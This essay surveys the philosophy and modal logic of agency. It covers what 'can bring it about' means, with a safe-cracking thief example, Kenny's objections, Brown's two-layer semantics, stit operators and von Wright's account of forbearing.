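# What it means that an agent can bring something about: ability, opportunity, awareness and discretion

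## What is being claimed when we say an agent can bring something about?

In the philosophy and logic of action, "agent i can bring it about that p" is a standard way to say what an agent is capable of. Here i stands for the agent, which may be a person, a group or a computer program, and p stands for any statement that is true or false, such as "the safe is open". The word "can" is the difficult part. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018), a survey of the field, gives the examples "She can win this match", "I can switch on the light if you want" and "He can! But he would be lucky!". Writers have called what such sentences express ability, capability, opportunity or power, terms whose senses differ and overlap.

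Take a thief in front of a safe. The dial accepts 1,000 combinations and exactly one of them, say 417, opens the door. The thief has a steady hand, he could set any of the 1,000, and he has time for one attempt. So some movement of his hand, available to him right now, would open the safe, but he does not know which. Can he open it? Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2013), in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, use a thief to make the point that the power to open a safe requires knowing its combination. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, has a woman named Maisy in the same position and finds it intuitively false that she can open the safe. (The figure of 1,000 and the single attempt are only there to make the case definite.)

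Small changes to the story show the different things that "can" may require. In each version, the thief knows the number and wants the money. If the bolt has rusted solid, so that none of the 1,000 settings moves it, the outcome is not *possible*. If the lock works but needs a very fine touch, and his hands shake, he lacks the *skill*, though he might hit the mark once by luck. If his hands are steady but he is behind a grille on the far side of the room while a clerk stands at the dial, he has no *opportunity*, although the clerk may still open the safe.

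The original thief, who does not have the number, lacks *awareness* of his opportunity, because there is no particular setting that he knows or believes would open the door. Agents have *discretion* when they are in a position to settle, knowingly and by their own choice, whether the outcome comes about. Suppose a thief has the number, but his partner is standing beside him and will dial 417 if he does not. The thief can open the safe himself, but he lacks discretion because he cannot settle whether it is opened. A thief who has the number and the dial to himself, but has promised his daughter to go straight, lacks only the *willingness* to open the safe.

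The separation is not perfect. If the bolt is rusted, the thief loses both the possibility of opening the safe and the opportunity to open it, even if he still has an opportunity to turn the dial. But he keeps his skill whether or not there is a grille in the way, and *ability* in the narrow sense means what the agent himself contributes in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* adds that an ability relates an agent to an action, so one can have an ability to speak French but not to understand it, since understanding French is not typically an action.

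Psychologists have found that people make some of the same distinctions. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes experiments by Malle and Knobe, whose subjects treated skill and awareness as separate components of intentional action. When a beginner's first dart hits the target and the next two miss, we attribute the hit to luck rather than skill. The experiments support the distinction between skill and awareness, but they don't show that "can" requires either, because they concern what people call intentional, not what people call possible for an agent.

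### Possible worlds and the notation

Logicians express these differences using *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could go, and logicians identify a statement with the set of worlds in which it is true. When the thief decides what to do, 1,001 worlds matter: one for each number he might dial, and one in which he dials nothing. Each world includes the result of the attempt. Suppose that he actually dials 200, and let p be "the safe is open" and q be "the right number is 417".

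| Formula | Reading | For the thief who dials 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ◇p | p is true in at least one alternative open at the moment | true, because of the world in which he dials 417 |
| □p | p is true in all of them | false |
| E_i p | i brings it about that p | false, but true in the world in which he dials 417 |
| ◇E_i p | in some alternative, i brings it about that p | true |
| Bel_i q | i believes that q | false |
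| K_i q | i knows that q | false |

Something is necessary in the sense of □ if nothing that anyone does now will make it otherwise. It is necessary in this sense that the safe is made of steel, though not as a matter of logic or mathematics. Each symbol can be defined using the other. ◇p is short for ¬□¬p, where ¬ means "not".

According to Herzig and colleagues, the main systems for the operator E_i share the principles that if i brings it about that p, then p is true, and that an agent who brings about each of two things brings about both together. The wording of the result makes no difference, so if Zorro and Don Diego Vega are the same man, whoever brings it about that Zorro is dead also brings it about that Don Diego is dead. The systems also share the principle that doing something implies being able to do it, in the loosest sense of "able". They differ on other points, such as whether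 anyone can bring it about that 2 + 2 = 4.

E_i does not require intention. Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, reads "x brings it about that A" as "x is responsible for its being the case that A", and he means this to cover unintended and even accidental consequences. A thief who dials 417 by luck brings it about that the safe is open.

Authors use different notation, and sometimes they mean different things by it. Lorini and colleagues write Does_i p to mean that i ensures, whatever the other agents do, that p is true at the next moment, so p may still be false while i is acting. They also define K_i p as correct belief, meaning that Bel_i p holds and p is true. Most philosophers require more than this for knowledge. On this definition, a thief who became convinced in a dream that the combination is 417 would know the combination, provided 417 is correct.

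### Naming the result or naming the action

"I bring it about that the computer is on" gives only a result, while "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button" also gives the means. Herzig and colleagues use this distinction to sort the logics of action into two families. In the first, an event is the set of worlds in which it occurs. In the second, it is a relation that links each world to the worlds the event may lead to. The second family grew out of propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists devised for reasoning about programs. Its characteristic formula is [i:a]p, which means "p holds after every occurrence of action a by agent i". In the safe example, [i:dial 417]p is true and [i:dial 200]p is false.

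Leaving out the means lets us avoid deciding what an action is, or how many actions someone performs in strangling a coyote. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 that a sentence presents someone as an agent exactly when "a sees to it that ..." is a useful paraphrase of it. "Queequeg struck home with his harpoon" passes this test on a careful reading, but "Queequeg's harpoon struck home" does not. Porello and Troquard (2018), in *Logics of Agency*, list nine phrases that Belnap considered, among them "brings it about that", "is responsible for the fact that" and "allows it to be the case that". He chose "sees to it that" because it carried the fewest further commitments. He also excluded dynamic logic from the logic of agency proper, on the grounds that it describes the processes of programs and commits its users to the existence of actions as things with names.

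Lorini and colleagues answer that a language eventually needs names for actions. Influencing a person often means getting that person to do, or refrain from doing, one particular action, and a language without names for actions cannot express this directly. Names also help us state what the thief does not know, namely that [i:dial 417]p.

### Where the question comes from

Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) studied the Latin verb *facere*, "to do", and took doing to be making something true or false. *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the idea with Anselm's own banishment: the king is responsible for Anselm's being in exile if and only if the king sees to it that Anselm is in exile. The analysis leaves out how the king did this. Segerberg, in *Getting Started*, a history of the field, credits Anselm with distinguishing "doing so that something is not" from "not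 doing so that it is", and with observing that, in the proper sense, a person does so that p only if p was false before. Segerberg cautions that treating *facere* as an operator on whole statements is a modern assumption, which Anselm may not have shared.

Modern work on the subject starts with Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1963 described acting as interfering with "the course of nature". His analysis compares three situations: how things are before the act, how they are after it, and how they would have been had the agent not interfered. A thief *produces* the open state of a safe if its door was shut, would have stayed shut, and is now open because of him. If he keeps a closing door open with his foot, he *sustains* its open state. *Destroying* a state means producing its absence, and *suppressing* it means sustaining its absence. Von Wright also distinguished two senses of "can" and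 defined forbearing, which in its weakest sense is not doing, on some occasion, something one can do.

In the same year Frederic Fitch published a paper that defined doing in terms of striving. Roughly, an agent does p if it strives for p, perhaps along with other things, and this striving causes p. Fitch defined what an agent *can* do by dropping the requirement that it actually strives and keeping the causal link. Segerberg found no trace of the paper's influence on later work.

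Stig Kanger, who came to the subject from the theory of rights, noticed that "i has a right against j to the effect that A" has several meanings, and that combining "it shall be that" with "sees to it that" separates them. Let A be "the deposit box is open". A customer has a *claim* against the bank if the bank shall see to it that the box is open. She has an *immunity* if the bank shall not see to it that the box is not open. She has what he called a *power* if it is not the case that she shall refrain from seeing to it that the box is open. This power is a kind of permission, so she still has it even if she has forgotten her number.

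In 1969, Brian Chellas published the first fully worked-out semantics for "sees to it that", which he used to analyse commands. Belnap's school developed his approach into the family of logics known as *stit*. In the 1970s, Ingmar Pörn defined "the agent brings it about that p" by two conditions: the truth of p must be necessary for something the agent does, and p might have been false but for the agent's action. Earlier systems in Pörn's line dealt only with what agents actually do, until Dag Elgesem added a separate operator for ability in 1993.

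In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring that a certain strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs a formal account of what a strategy can achieve. Later logics for systems of several agents describe what a group can enforce no matter what everyone else does.

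*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) adds a weaker sense of "can" that depends on knowing other people's plans. For example, Henry can meet Sue tomorrow because he knows that she means to be at the chess match at ten. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) cites older philosophical work on ability by J. L. Austin and Anthony Kenny, as well as recent logics of awareness.

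### What depends on the definition

Many philosophers accept that an agent has a duty to do something only if it can do it. Suppose a child is shut in the safe and a bystander stands at the dial without knowing the number. If "can" requires only that some available movement would open the door, the bystander may have a duty to open it, and may have failed in that duty if he dials 200. If "can" also requires awareness of which movement that is, he has no such duty, though he may have a duty to try, or to fetch someone who knows the number. Von Wright worked on the logic of action for this kind of reason, having set out to build a logic of obligation and become convinced that obligation could not be understood without action.

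*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) describes bringing something about as reflecting some responsibility for the resulting state of affairs. On Sergot's reading, this includes what an agent does unwittingly, so a clerk who happens to open the safe by leaning on the dial is responsible for its being open. Whether he is to blame is a separate question, which usually depends on what he knew and whether he could have avoided opening it. Judging whether he could have avoided it requires a definition of "can".

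In political theory the dispute is about power. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, holds that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Brian Barry argued that getting what one wants without intervening is not evidence of power. If a shopkeeper's safe opens by timer every morning, the shopkeeper benefits, but that alone doesn't show that they have any power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends the view that some agents have power through their place in a social structure, and cites Barry's argument as a challenge to it.

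What we decide about an agent's ability to bring something about also applies to power over other people. Lorini and colleagues define the power to influence someone as the power to bring it about that this person intends to do, or not to do, a certain action, and the power to persuade someone as the power to bring it about that the person believes something. Suppose a politician would win the election if he gave one particular speech out of a thousand, but he has no idea which. Whether he has power over the voters depends, as with the thief and the safe, on whether an agent can bring something about without knowing which action would do it.

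## Why is it not enough that the outcome is possible?

The simplest definition of ability treats "can" as a kind of "possibly". "Mary can hit the dartboard" then means ◇(Mary hits the dartboard), which is true if she hits it in at least one alternative. In *Week 1*, a set of seminar notes on ability, Mandelkern (2024) quotes an early version from von Wright, who in 1951 took "Jones can speak German" to mean that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German.

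Which alternatives count depends on which facts we hold fixed. David Lewis observed in 1976 that he, unlike an ape, could speak Finnish if we consider only the larynx and the nervous system. If we also consider his lack of training, he could not. The linguist Angelika Kratzer later developed a general theory in which "can" and "may" express possibility (◇), "must" expresses necessity (□), and the context determines which facts are held fixed. The proposal is hard to refute with a single example because a defender can usually reply that the example holds the wrong facts fixed.

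Anthony Kenny (1976) instead asked which inferences with "can" are valid. He treated "I can bring it about that" as a single operator and checked whether it obeys the laws of ◇. Here, Can p means "the agent can bring it about that p".

### Lucky hits

Whatever is actually the case is possible, so p implies ◇p. Kenny denied that "can" is a ◇ of this kind, because a person may do something without having the ability to do it, so p does not imply Can p. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Pope Pius XII gave a speech in English to American servicemen, having learned it by heart with an elocutionist's help, but he could not, in the normal sense, speak English. Kenny himself spelled "seize" correctly half the time, but he could not spell it, because he was guessing at the order of the vowels.

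He allowed that one performance is sometimes enough to show an ability. If a man pushes his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, nobody will put it down to luck. But p logically implies Can p only if a single success is always enough.

This objection alone does not defeat the proposal. As Mandelkern notes, p does not imply ◇p in some ordinary modal logics. But a defender who adopts one must accept that the actual world is sometimes not among the alternatives that count, which means holding fixed something that is not a fact. It is also hard to know what to hold fixed. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, at random. If we hold fixed only her build and position, it is possible that she hits it, so "Susie can hit the bullseye" is true, which many people hesitate to accept. If we hold fixed enough to make the sentence false, we have to say that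 she cannot hit the bullseye while admitting that she might be about to.

If we count only the alternatives in which things go normally, a standard of normality that excludes a lucky bullseye will tend to exclude some things an agent can do as well. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine that Susie is a small child. She can certainly utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", but doing so would be at least as abnormal for her as hitting a bullseye.

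### Red or black

Kenny's second objection does not depend on which facts we hold fixed. Given a pack of cards, he can pick out, on request, a card that is either red or black, but he cannot pick out a red card on request or a black card on request. Similarly, a darts player may be sure of hitting the board without being sure of hitting the top half when told to, or the bottom half when told to. Let r be "I pick a red card", b be "I pick a black card", and ∨ mean "or". Then Can (r ∨ b) is true, but Can r and Can b are both false.

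A simple ◇ cannot behave like this. If ◇(r ∨ b) is true, there is some alternative in which I pick a red card or a black one. In that alternative the card has a definite colour, so either ◇r or ◇b is true. Logicians say that ◇ *distributes* over "or". The argument works for any set of alternatives, so choosing the set more carefully does not help. Kenny concluded that possible-worlds semantics could not capture the logic of ability.

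He also held that the President of the United States can bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. This complicates the card example. Every card in the pack is red or black, so "I pick a red card or a black card" amounts to "I pick a card". This is not a case of "p or not p", because I may leave the pack alone. But if someone forces me to take a card, I will pick a red or a black card whatever I do. If nobody can bring about what is bound to happen anyway, I cannot bring this about, so Can (r ∨ b) is false and the counterexample disappears. The card example therefore works only if the player is free not to draw, just as the darts example works only if the player could miss the board.

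With that condition in place, Kenny's claims are consistent, and Dag Elgesem's logic of ability accommodates all of them. As Herzig and colleagues present it, each agent has a function that takes a goal and returns the set of worlds in which the agent realises its ability to reach that goal. The agent is able to reach the goal if this set is not empty. The set for "p or not p" is always empty, so no agent has the power that Kenny denied to the President. In the card example, the function can return the worlds in which I draw a card when the goal is r ∨ b, and the empty set when the goal is r alone or b alone. (Herzig and colleagues suggest refuting distribution by taking the second statement to be the negation of the first. This does not work, because the counterexample would then need an agent who is able to bring about "p or not p".) But the function only records Kenny's verdicts, and does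 not explain why drawing a card puts r ∨ b within my reach but not r.

Kenny himself suggested separating the possibility from the action and writing "I can bring it about that p" as ◇Dp, where D means "I bring it about that". Whether this works depends on how strong D is. If I draw a red card by luck, I do in a sense bring it about that I have a red card (r), just as the lucky thief brings it about that the safe is open. In that sense of D, ◇Dr is true and the problem returns, so D has to mean something closer to *ensuring* the result.

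### Brown's two layers

Mark Brown took this route in *On the logic of ability* (1988). According to Mandelkern (2024, *Week 2*), Brown's idea was that someone who can hit the bullseye has an action available that would assure it, not just some chance of success if they try. Brown therefore replaced the set of possible worlds with a set of *clusters* of worlds. Each cluster corresponds to one thing the agent could do, and contains all the ways things might turn out if the agent did it. "Can p" is true if p is true in every world of at least one cluster.

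The definition combines ◇, for "some" option the agent has, with □, for "every" outcome of that option, and is often written ◇□p. *Free choice and distribution over disjunction* (Nouwen 2018) gives about the smallest model in which distribution fails. The agent has only one option, with two possible outcomes. Only p is true in the first, and only q in the second. The option guarantees p ∨ q, but it guarantees neither p nor q.

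Brown therefore accepts Kenny's examples but rejects his conclusion. Each of the two layers obeys the usual laws of modal logic, but their combination does not. The drawback, as Mandelkern points out, is that "can" no longer has the same simple meaning as the other possibility words. That shared meaning was much of the attraction of Kratzer's theory.

### Choices on a tree: Chellas's operator

The stit family of logics has the same pattern and adds an account of where the clusters come from. These logics treat time as a tree that branches towards the future. A *moment* is a point on the tree, and a *history* is a complete path through it. At each moment, every agent has a set of choices, and each choice keeps some of the histories that pass through the moment and rules out the rest. Brian Chellas's operator [i cstit: p], read as "i sees to it that p", is true at a moment on a history if p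 is true on every history that i's choice there keeps open. We write ◇[i cstit: p] to say that i is *able* to see to it that p, where ◇ means "on some history through the moment".

Suppose a dealer tosses a coin and puts one card face down on a table, a red card if the coin lands heads and a black one if it lands tails. At the same moment as the dealer puts down the card, a player must commit to drawing it or leaving it. The player's choices are the rows.

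| | Heads: red card | Tails: black card |
|---|---|---|
| **Player draws** | draws a red card | draws a black card |
| **Player leaves the card** | draws nothing | draws nothing |

Let r be "the player draws a red card" and b be "the player draws a black card". An outcome is possible if it is true in at least one cell, and the player can secure it if it is true in every cell of some row. If a dealer chooses the colour instead of the coin, the grid stays the same, but its columns become the dealer's choices. The dealer can then secure an outcome if it is true in every cell of some column.

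| Statement | Possible? | Can the player secure it? | Can the dealer secure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | yes | no | no |
| b | yes | no | no |
| r ∨ b | yes | yes, by drawing | no |
| ¬r | yes | yes, by leaving the card | yes, by choosing black |
| r ∨ ¬r | yes | yes, by doing anything | yes, by doing anything |

Suppose that the player draws and the card is red. Then r is true, but ◇[player cstit: r] is false, because the same choice would have produced a black card if the coin had landed the other way. So a lucky success does not show ability, as Kenny wanted. If the player *sees to it* that p, the player is still able to see to it that p, but none of the lucky player's choices guarantees a red card. Distribution also fails, because drawing guarantees r ∨ b, but no choice guarantees r and no choice guarantees b. The third line of the table shows that Herzig and colleagues are mistaken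 in describing ◇[i cstit: p] as an ordinary diamond that conflicts with Kenny's requirements.

Kenny's claim about Moscow is false here. The player can secure r ∨ ¬r by doing anything, since it is true in every cell. Similarly, in Chellas's logic every agent sees to whatever is already settled, including that 2 + 2 = 4. More generally, a row that guarantees p also guarantees p ∨ q, so Can p always implies Can (p ∨ q). To agree with Kenny, we have to add the condition that p could have been false, as the *deliberative* stit operator does. Mandelkern finds Kenny's argument good for "can bring it about that" but is not sure that it extends to plain "can".

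The grid has no empty cells, as stit logics require. Whatever each agent chooses, the choices must be possible together. So if the player can secure p, the dealer cannot secure ¬p, because the player's row and the dealer's column meet in a cell where both would have to be true. In the example, the player can secure r ∨ b, so the dealer cannot ensure that the player draws nothing. Herzig and colleagues give a case in which the requirement looks too strong. Two people stand in front of a door too narrow for both, so each can enter only if the other waits. If the choices are "enter" and "wait", one cell is empty. If they are "try to enter" and "wait", every cell is filled, though in one of them both people fail. The requirement therefore suits choosing and trying better than doing.

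### What an agent can enforce against the others

Marc Pauly's *coalition logic* describes what an agent or a group can ensure at the next step no matter what everyone else does. Herzig and colleagues report that this notion of ability matches ◇[i cstit: Xp], where X means "at the next moment". In the card game, neither the player nor the dealer alone can ensure r, but together they can, by choosing red and drawing.

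The X also helps avoid a third law that Kenny rejected, according to which being able to acquire an ability implies already having it. When a German department asks an applicant whether he can speak German, he should not answer "yes" on the grounds that he could take courses for three years. If we treat the courses as one step, he can choose now to be able to speak German at the next moment, but no choice he has now results in his speaking it at the next moment. Without the X, all the choices belong to a single moment, and the law holds.

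*Alternating-time temporal logic*, by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, extends this to longer periods. It replaces the single choice with a *strategy*, which specifies what the agent will do in each situation that may arise. If the thief from the first section has time for 1,000 attempts instead of one, dialing every number in turn is a strategy that guarantees the safe will eventually be open. With only one attempt, he still counts as able to open it in the standard versions of these logics, because a strategy may depend on any feature of the situation, including which number works, whether or not the agent has access to that feature. Other versions restrict what the agent can observe.

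### Does English agree?

Some evidence from ordinary speech supports the two-layer reading. Willer, in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, compares a darts player with her dart. We can accept "Mary can hit the board" while rejecting both "Mary can hit the top half of the board" and "Mary can hit the lower half of the board". But anyone who accepts "The dart can hit the board" also accepts either that it can hit the top half or that it can hit the lower half. The same is true of "Mary might hit the board" and "Mary is permitted to hit the board". Distribution fails exactly where the sentence is about someone's action, which is where Brown's second layer should make a difference.

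Negative sentences cause more trouble for Brown's definition, on which "I can't win" means only that no option guarantees that I win. Suppose I will draw a card and win if it is a club. No option guarantees a club, so the sentence should be true, yet Mandelkern judges that I could not properly assert it. It is also awkward to say "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might", although Brown's definition makes this consistent. Similarly, "Mary cannot but hit the board" should mean that she will hit it no matter what she does. If "can" means that some option guarantees the result, then "cannot but" means only that every option leaves the result possible, which is far too weak. Mandelkern and colleagues say that Brown accepted this consequence and took the counterpart of "can" to be "might", which they find implausible.

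These judgements conflict with Kenny's first objection. If "she can't" implies "she won't", then "she will" implies "she can", and a lucky hit shows ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Probabilities, Free Will*, presents both intuitions. It sounds incoherent to say that Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed but can't hit it. But ability also seems to require some control, and Susie has none.

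Schwarz argues that ability statements are ambiguous. On one reading an accidental performance is enough, and on the other, which matters more in normative contexts, more is required. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, keeps the simple ◇ and adds a *presupposition*, a condition that must hold for the sentence to be either true or false. The condition is that in every relevant alternative in which the agent does the thing, some state of the agent, such as an intention to throw, is causally sufficient for it in the circumstances. If this condition fails, as it does when Ava holds a ticket in a fair lottery, "Ava is able to win" and "Ava is unable to win" are both defective. Santorio's condition doesn't mention agency, which he considers an advantage because we also say that steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons.

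Willer's account keeps the two layers but gives separate rules for accepting and rejecting a sentence with "can", so "can't" may mean more than the absence of a guarantee.

"Betty can balance a fishing rod on her nose or on her chin" suggests that she can do either, just as "You may pick an apple or a pear" suggests that you may pick either. Linguists call this *free choice*, and a widespread explanation relies on distribution, the law that Kenny rejected for "can". Nouwen observes that nobody balances a fishing rod by accident. Each thing Betty might do either reliably keeps the rod up or reliably lets it fall. Nouwen calls such abilities *homogeneous*, and for them distribution holds even with two layers. If an option guarantees p ∨ q and settles whether p and whether q, it must guarantee at least one of p and q. Drawing a card doesn't settle its colour, so the card example is unaffected.

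But homogeneity doesn't predict where free choice appears. Nouwen finds that "Oscar can walk or talk" is an odd way to report that a child can do both, though nobody walks by accident either. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability, free choice, and distribution*, suspects that free choice depends on whether there is an obvious goal. If we ask what Oscar can do to impress his grandfather, "He can walk or talk" does convey that he can choose either. The same notes also raise a doubt about Kenny's data, since people may be reluctant to accept "I can hit the top or the bottom of the dartboard" because it suggests that the speaker can hit whichever they like.

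How much this matters depends on what we want from the definition. The way people use "can't" is good evidence that English "can" does not simply mean ◇□, but it doesn't show that the notion of securing an outcome is defective. In the card game, "the player cannot secure a red card" and "the player will not draw a red card" are different claims, and the notation distinguishes them even if "can't" tends to blur the difference. That is a reason to use the notation when judging what an agent is capable of.

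### The right option among many

The second layer matters only when an option has more than one possible outcome. If every option has exactly one outcome, "some option guarantees p" is true whenever p is possible, and Brown's definition gives the same results as the simple ◇. The thief is in this situation because each setting of the dial either opens the safe or doesn't.

Kenny's own card example may face the same problem. In the game with the dealer, the colour was still open when the player chose, but in an ordinary pack spread face down on a table, the colours are already fixed. If "take this card" counts as a separate option for each of the 52 cards, then 26 of the options guarantee a red card, and Kenny can pick a red card after all. To get his verdict that he can't, we have to treat the 52 options as one, "take a card", whose outcome varies. Mandelkern (2024), in *Probabilities; free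 will; history versus laws*, describes a similar case. Ann has two packs and must draw a club without looking. The chance that she can do it seems to be 1/4 if we consider her trying to draw a club, and 1 if we consider her trying to draw a particular card that is in fact a club.

The natural reason to treat the options as one is that the player can't tell them apart. Willer builds this into the account by counting an action as available only if the agent understands well enough how to achieve the result. On this account, someone who can easily pick a raffle ticket cannot just pick a winning one. But Willer leaves open what this understanding consists in, and Brown's clusters and Chellas's choices are defined without reference to it. By their definitions, the thief can open the safe, because one of his settings guarantees that it opens.

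## Is being able to do something the same as either doing it or forbearing?

If the thief could have opened the safe but dialed 200, he left undone something he could do. Von Wright called this *forbearing*. His account suggests another way to explain "can": an agent who has an opportunity to do something can do it if and only if the agent either does it or forbears from it. If this definition worked, we could replace claims about what an agent might do with claims about what the agent does or leaves undone.

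### Von Wright's equivalence

According to the definition in von Wright's *Act and Ability* (1963), the third chapter of *Norm and Action*, an agent forbears from doing a thing on some occasion if and only if the agent can do it but does not. Nobody forbears from closing a window that is already closed, or from changing the weather, because nobody can do these things. Forbearing also differs from preventing. Someone who holds a door shut against a spring is acting, whereas someone can forbear from opening a door while doing nothing at all.

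An *opportunity* for an act is an occasion with the features that make the act logically possible. An agent has an opportunity to open a door only if the door is closed and will not open "of itself". If a spring pulls the door open as soon as it closes, there is no such act as opening it, though there may be an act of keeping it closed. A person can have an opportunity in this sense without the skill to use it.

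Von Wright chose to count a failed attempt by someone who has the ability as forbearing, though he thought we were also free to treat it as something between doing and forbearing. His choice means that doing and forbearing cover every case in which an agent has both the ability and the opportunity. He admitted that "failing to do" might fit ordinary usage better than "forbearing".

The equivalence can be proved in a few steps. Let C be "the agent can do it", D be "the agent does it" and F be "the agent forbears from it". F is short for C ∧ ¬D, which means "the agent can do it and does not do it".

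1. Suppose C. Either D or ¬D is true. If ¬D is true, then so is C ∧ ¬D, which is F. So C implies D ∨ F.
2. Suppose F. Then C is true by the definition of F.
3. Suppose D. Then C is true, provided that doing something implies being able to do it.

Only the third step needs more than logic and the definition, and Kenny rejected it because of lucky hits. Von Wright's answer depends on his two senses of "can do". The *can do of success* concerns a single occasion and requires only that the agent's efforts succeed. The *can do of ability* concerns a kind of act and requires the agent to know how to do it and to succeed on most occasions. If someone opens a door with a complicated lock by haphazard movements, he could open it that time, but he cannot open doors of that type. In the first sense, the third step is trivial. In the second sense, it holds because von Wright counts a lucky opening only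 as a consequence of the person's movements, not as the result of an act.

Forbearing requires the second sense of "can". If people could do something only on the occasions when they actually did it, anyone who didn't do it would have been unable to, and nobody would ever forbear from anything. So in the equivalence, "can" has to mean that the agent has both the general ability and an opportunity to use it.

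It follows that whoever can do a thing can also forbear from it, and vice versa. This may seem wrong, because we can apparently leave alone many more things than we can do. Von Wright thought this impression came partly from confusing doing with trying. Suppose a man stands on the bank of a river that is too wide for him to swim across. If he is unsure whether he would reach the other side, he can try, so by staying on the bank he forbears from *trying* to swim across, but not from swimming across. A stronger swimmer who could make it but stays beside him does forbear from swimming across, although the two behave in the same way. Von Wright granted that forbearing is easier in one respect, since an agent who has learned to do something normally needs no further know-how to forbear from it.

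The example of the two swimmers gives us reason to doubt that "can" could be explained by what agents do and leave undone. To know whether a man on the bank is forbearing from swimming across, we must first know whether he can swim across.

### Refraining in stit logic

Stit logics define forbearing, known there as *refraining*, without using the word "can". Chellas's operator is unsuitable for this definition. In Ruhr University Bochum's lecture notes *Seeing to it that*, a student chooses between slacking and studying, and neither choice affects whether it rains. Under Chellas's operator, she sees to it that she doesn't see to it that it rains. But she isn't refraining from making it rain, since she couldn't make it rain.

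The *deliberative stit* operator adds the condition that things could have turned out otherwise. [i dstit: p] is true at a moment on a history if and only if:

- p is true on every history that i's choice keeps open, and
- p is false on at least one history through the moment.

In other words, [i dstit: p] is [i cstit: p] ∧ ◇¬p. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, credits the operator to John Horty and, before him, von Kutschera. Karpov (2022), in *How Many Ways are there Not to Act?*, traces its name to Aristotle's remark that nobody deliberates about the past, because only the future can be otherwise. The name can mislead, because neither condition requires the agent to deliberate or even know what its choice will bring about.

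The second condition is weaker than von Wright's. According to van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, his theory requires that acting ensures one result and not acting ensures the opposite, so the agent alone decides what happens. They find this too strong, because other agents and nature also influence what happens. On their account, I can open a parcel by cutting the tape if cutting it ensures that the parcel is open and not cutting it might leave the parcel closed. The deliberative operator has the same two conditions.

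Refraining can be defined with this operator in two natural ways. The first follows von Wright and says that i does not see to it that p, but it is possible that i sees to it that p (¬[i dstit: p] ∧ ◇[i dstit: p]). The second, which stit logicians have adopted as standard, treats refraining as itself something the agent does, so that i sees to it that i does not see to it that p ([i dstit: ¬[i dstit: p]]). Neither definition applies to the student and the rain.

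### The derivation

Let D be [i dstit: p] and R be [i dstit: ¬D], the second definition of refraining. The claim is that ◇D is true exactly when D ∨ R is true.

D has the same truth value on every history that a single choice keeps open, because its first condition depends only on which choice i makes and its second depends only on the moment.

1. Suppose ◇D. If D is true on the actual history, then D ∨ R is true.
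2. If D is false on the actual history, then ¬D is true there, and so it is true on every history that i's choice keeps open. This is the first condition for R.
3. Because ◇D is true, D is true on some history through the moment, and ¬D is false on that history. This is the second condition for R, so R is true.
4. For the other direction, suppose D. The actual history passes through the moment, so ◇D is true.
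5. Suppose R instead. By its second condition, ¬D is false on some history through the moment. D is true on that history, so ◇D is true.

This agrees with the original literature. Karpov reports that *The deliberative stit* (Belnap and Horty, 1995) proved the two definitions of refraining equivalent, so that R is true exactly when ◇D ∧ ¬D is. Replacing R with ◇D ∧ ¬D turns D ∨ R into D ∨ (◇D ∧ ¬D), which is just ◇D because D implies ◇D. The Bochum notes prove the same equivalence step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes the two definitions as equivalent in some frameworks, so the result depends on how we model action.

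Von Wright's reciprocity also has a counterpart here. If i is able to see to it that p, then p is false on some history through the moment. On that history i does not see to it that p but could have, so i refrains. The ability to act therefore implies the ability to refrain, and the converse holds by step 5. Belnap asked whether a parent who saw to it that his children were educated could have seen to it that he did not see to it that they were educated. With the deliberative operator, he could have.

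We can check the result on the card game from the previous section, in which a player draws a card or leaves it while a coin determines its colour. As before, r is "the player draws a red card" and b is "the player draws a black card".

| Outcome | If the player draws | If the player leaves the card | Able to see to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ∨ b | sees to it | refrains | yes |
| ¬r | refrains | sees to it | yes |
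| r | neither | neither | no |
| r ∨ ¬r | neither | neither | no |

As before, drawing a red card by luck does not show ability. The second line is less natural, because it means an agent may refrain from seeing to an outcome that happens anyway. For example, a player who draws refrains from *ensuring* that there is no red card, even if the card turns out to be black.

Suppose a thief who knows the combination to a safe holds back, and his partner dials it. In stit logic, the thief refrained from opening the safe. Von Wright would say that he did not forbear from opening it, because the opportunity to forbear was gone once his partner opened it. On von Wright's account, the safe stays shut whenever someone forbears from opening it. The stit theorem therefore has the same form as his equivalence but uses a slightly different notion of forbearing.

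Karpov's related complaint is that the stit definition doesn't distinguish between different ways of not acting. Someone who replies to an invitation with "No" ensures that he will stay away, while someone who replies "I'll come if she doesn't" leaves the matter to another person. If each could have promised to come, then by the definition both refrain from ensuring that they come.

### Testing it as an analysis of "can"

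Von Wright's version is circular as a definition. If we replace "forbears" with its definition, "the agent can do it if and only if the agent does it or forbears from it" becomes "the agent can do it if and only if the agent does it, or can do it and doesn't". For an agent who doesn't do the thing, this reduces to "the agent can do it if and only if the agent can do it". We need a definition of "can" for these cases, because when someone has done a thing, we already have some evidence that they were able to.

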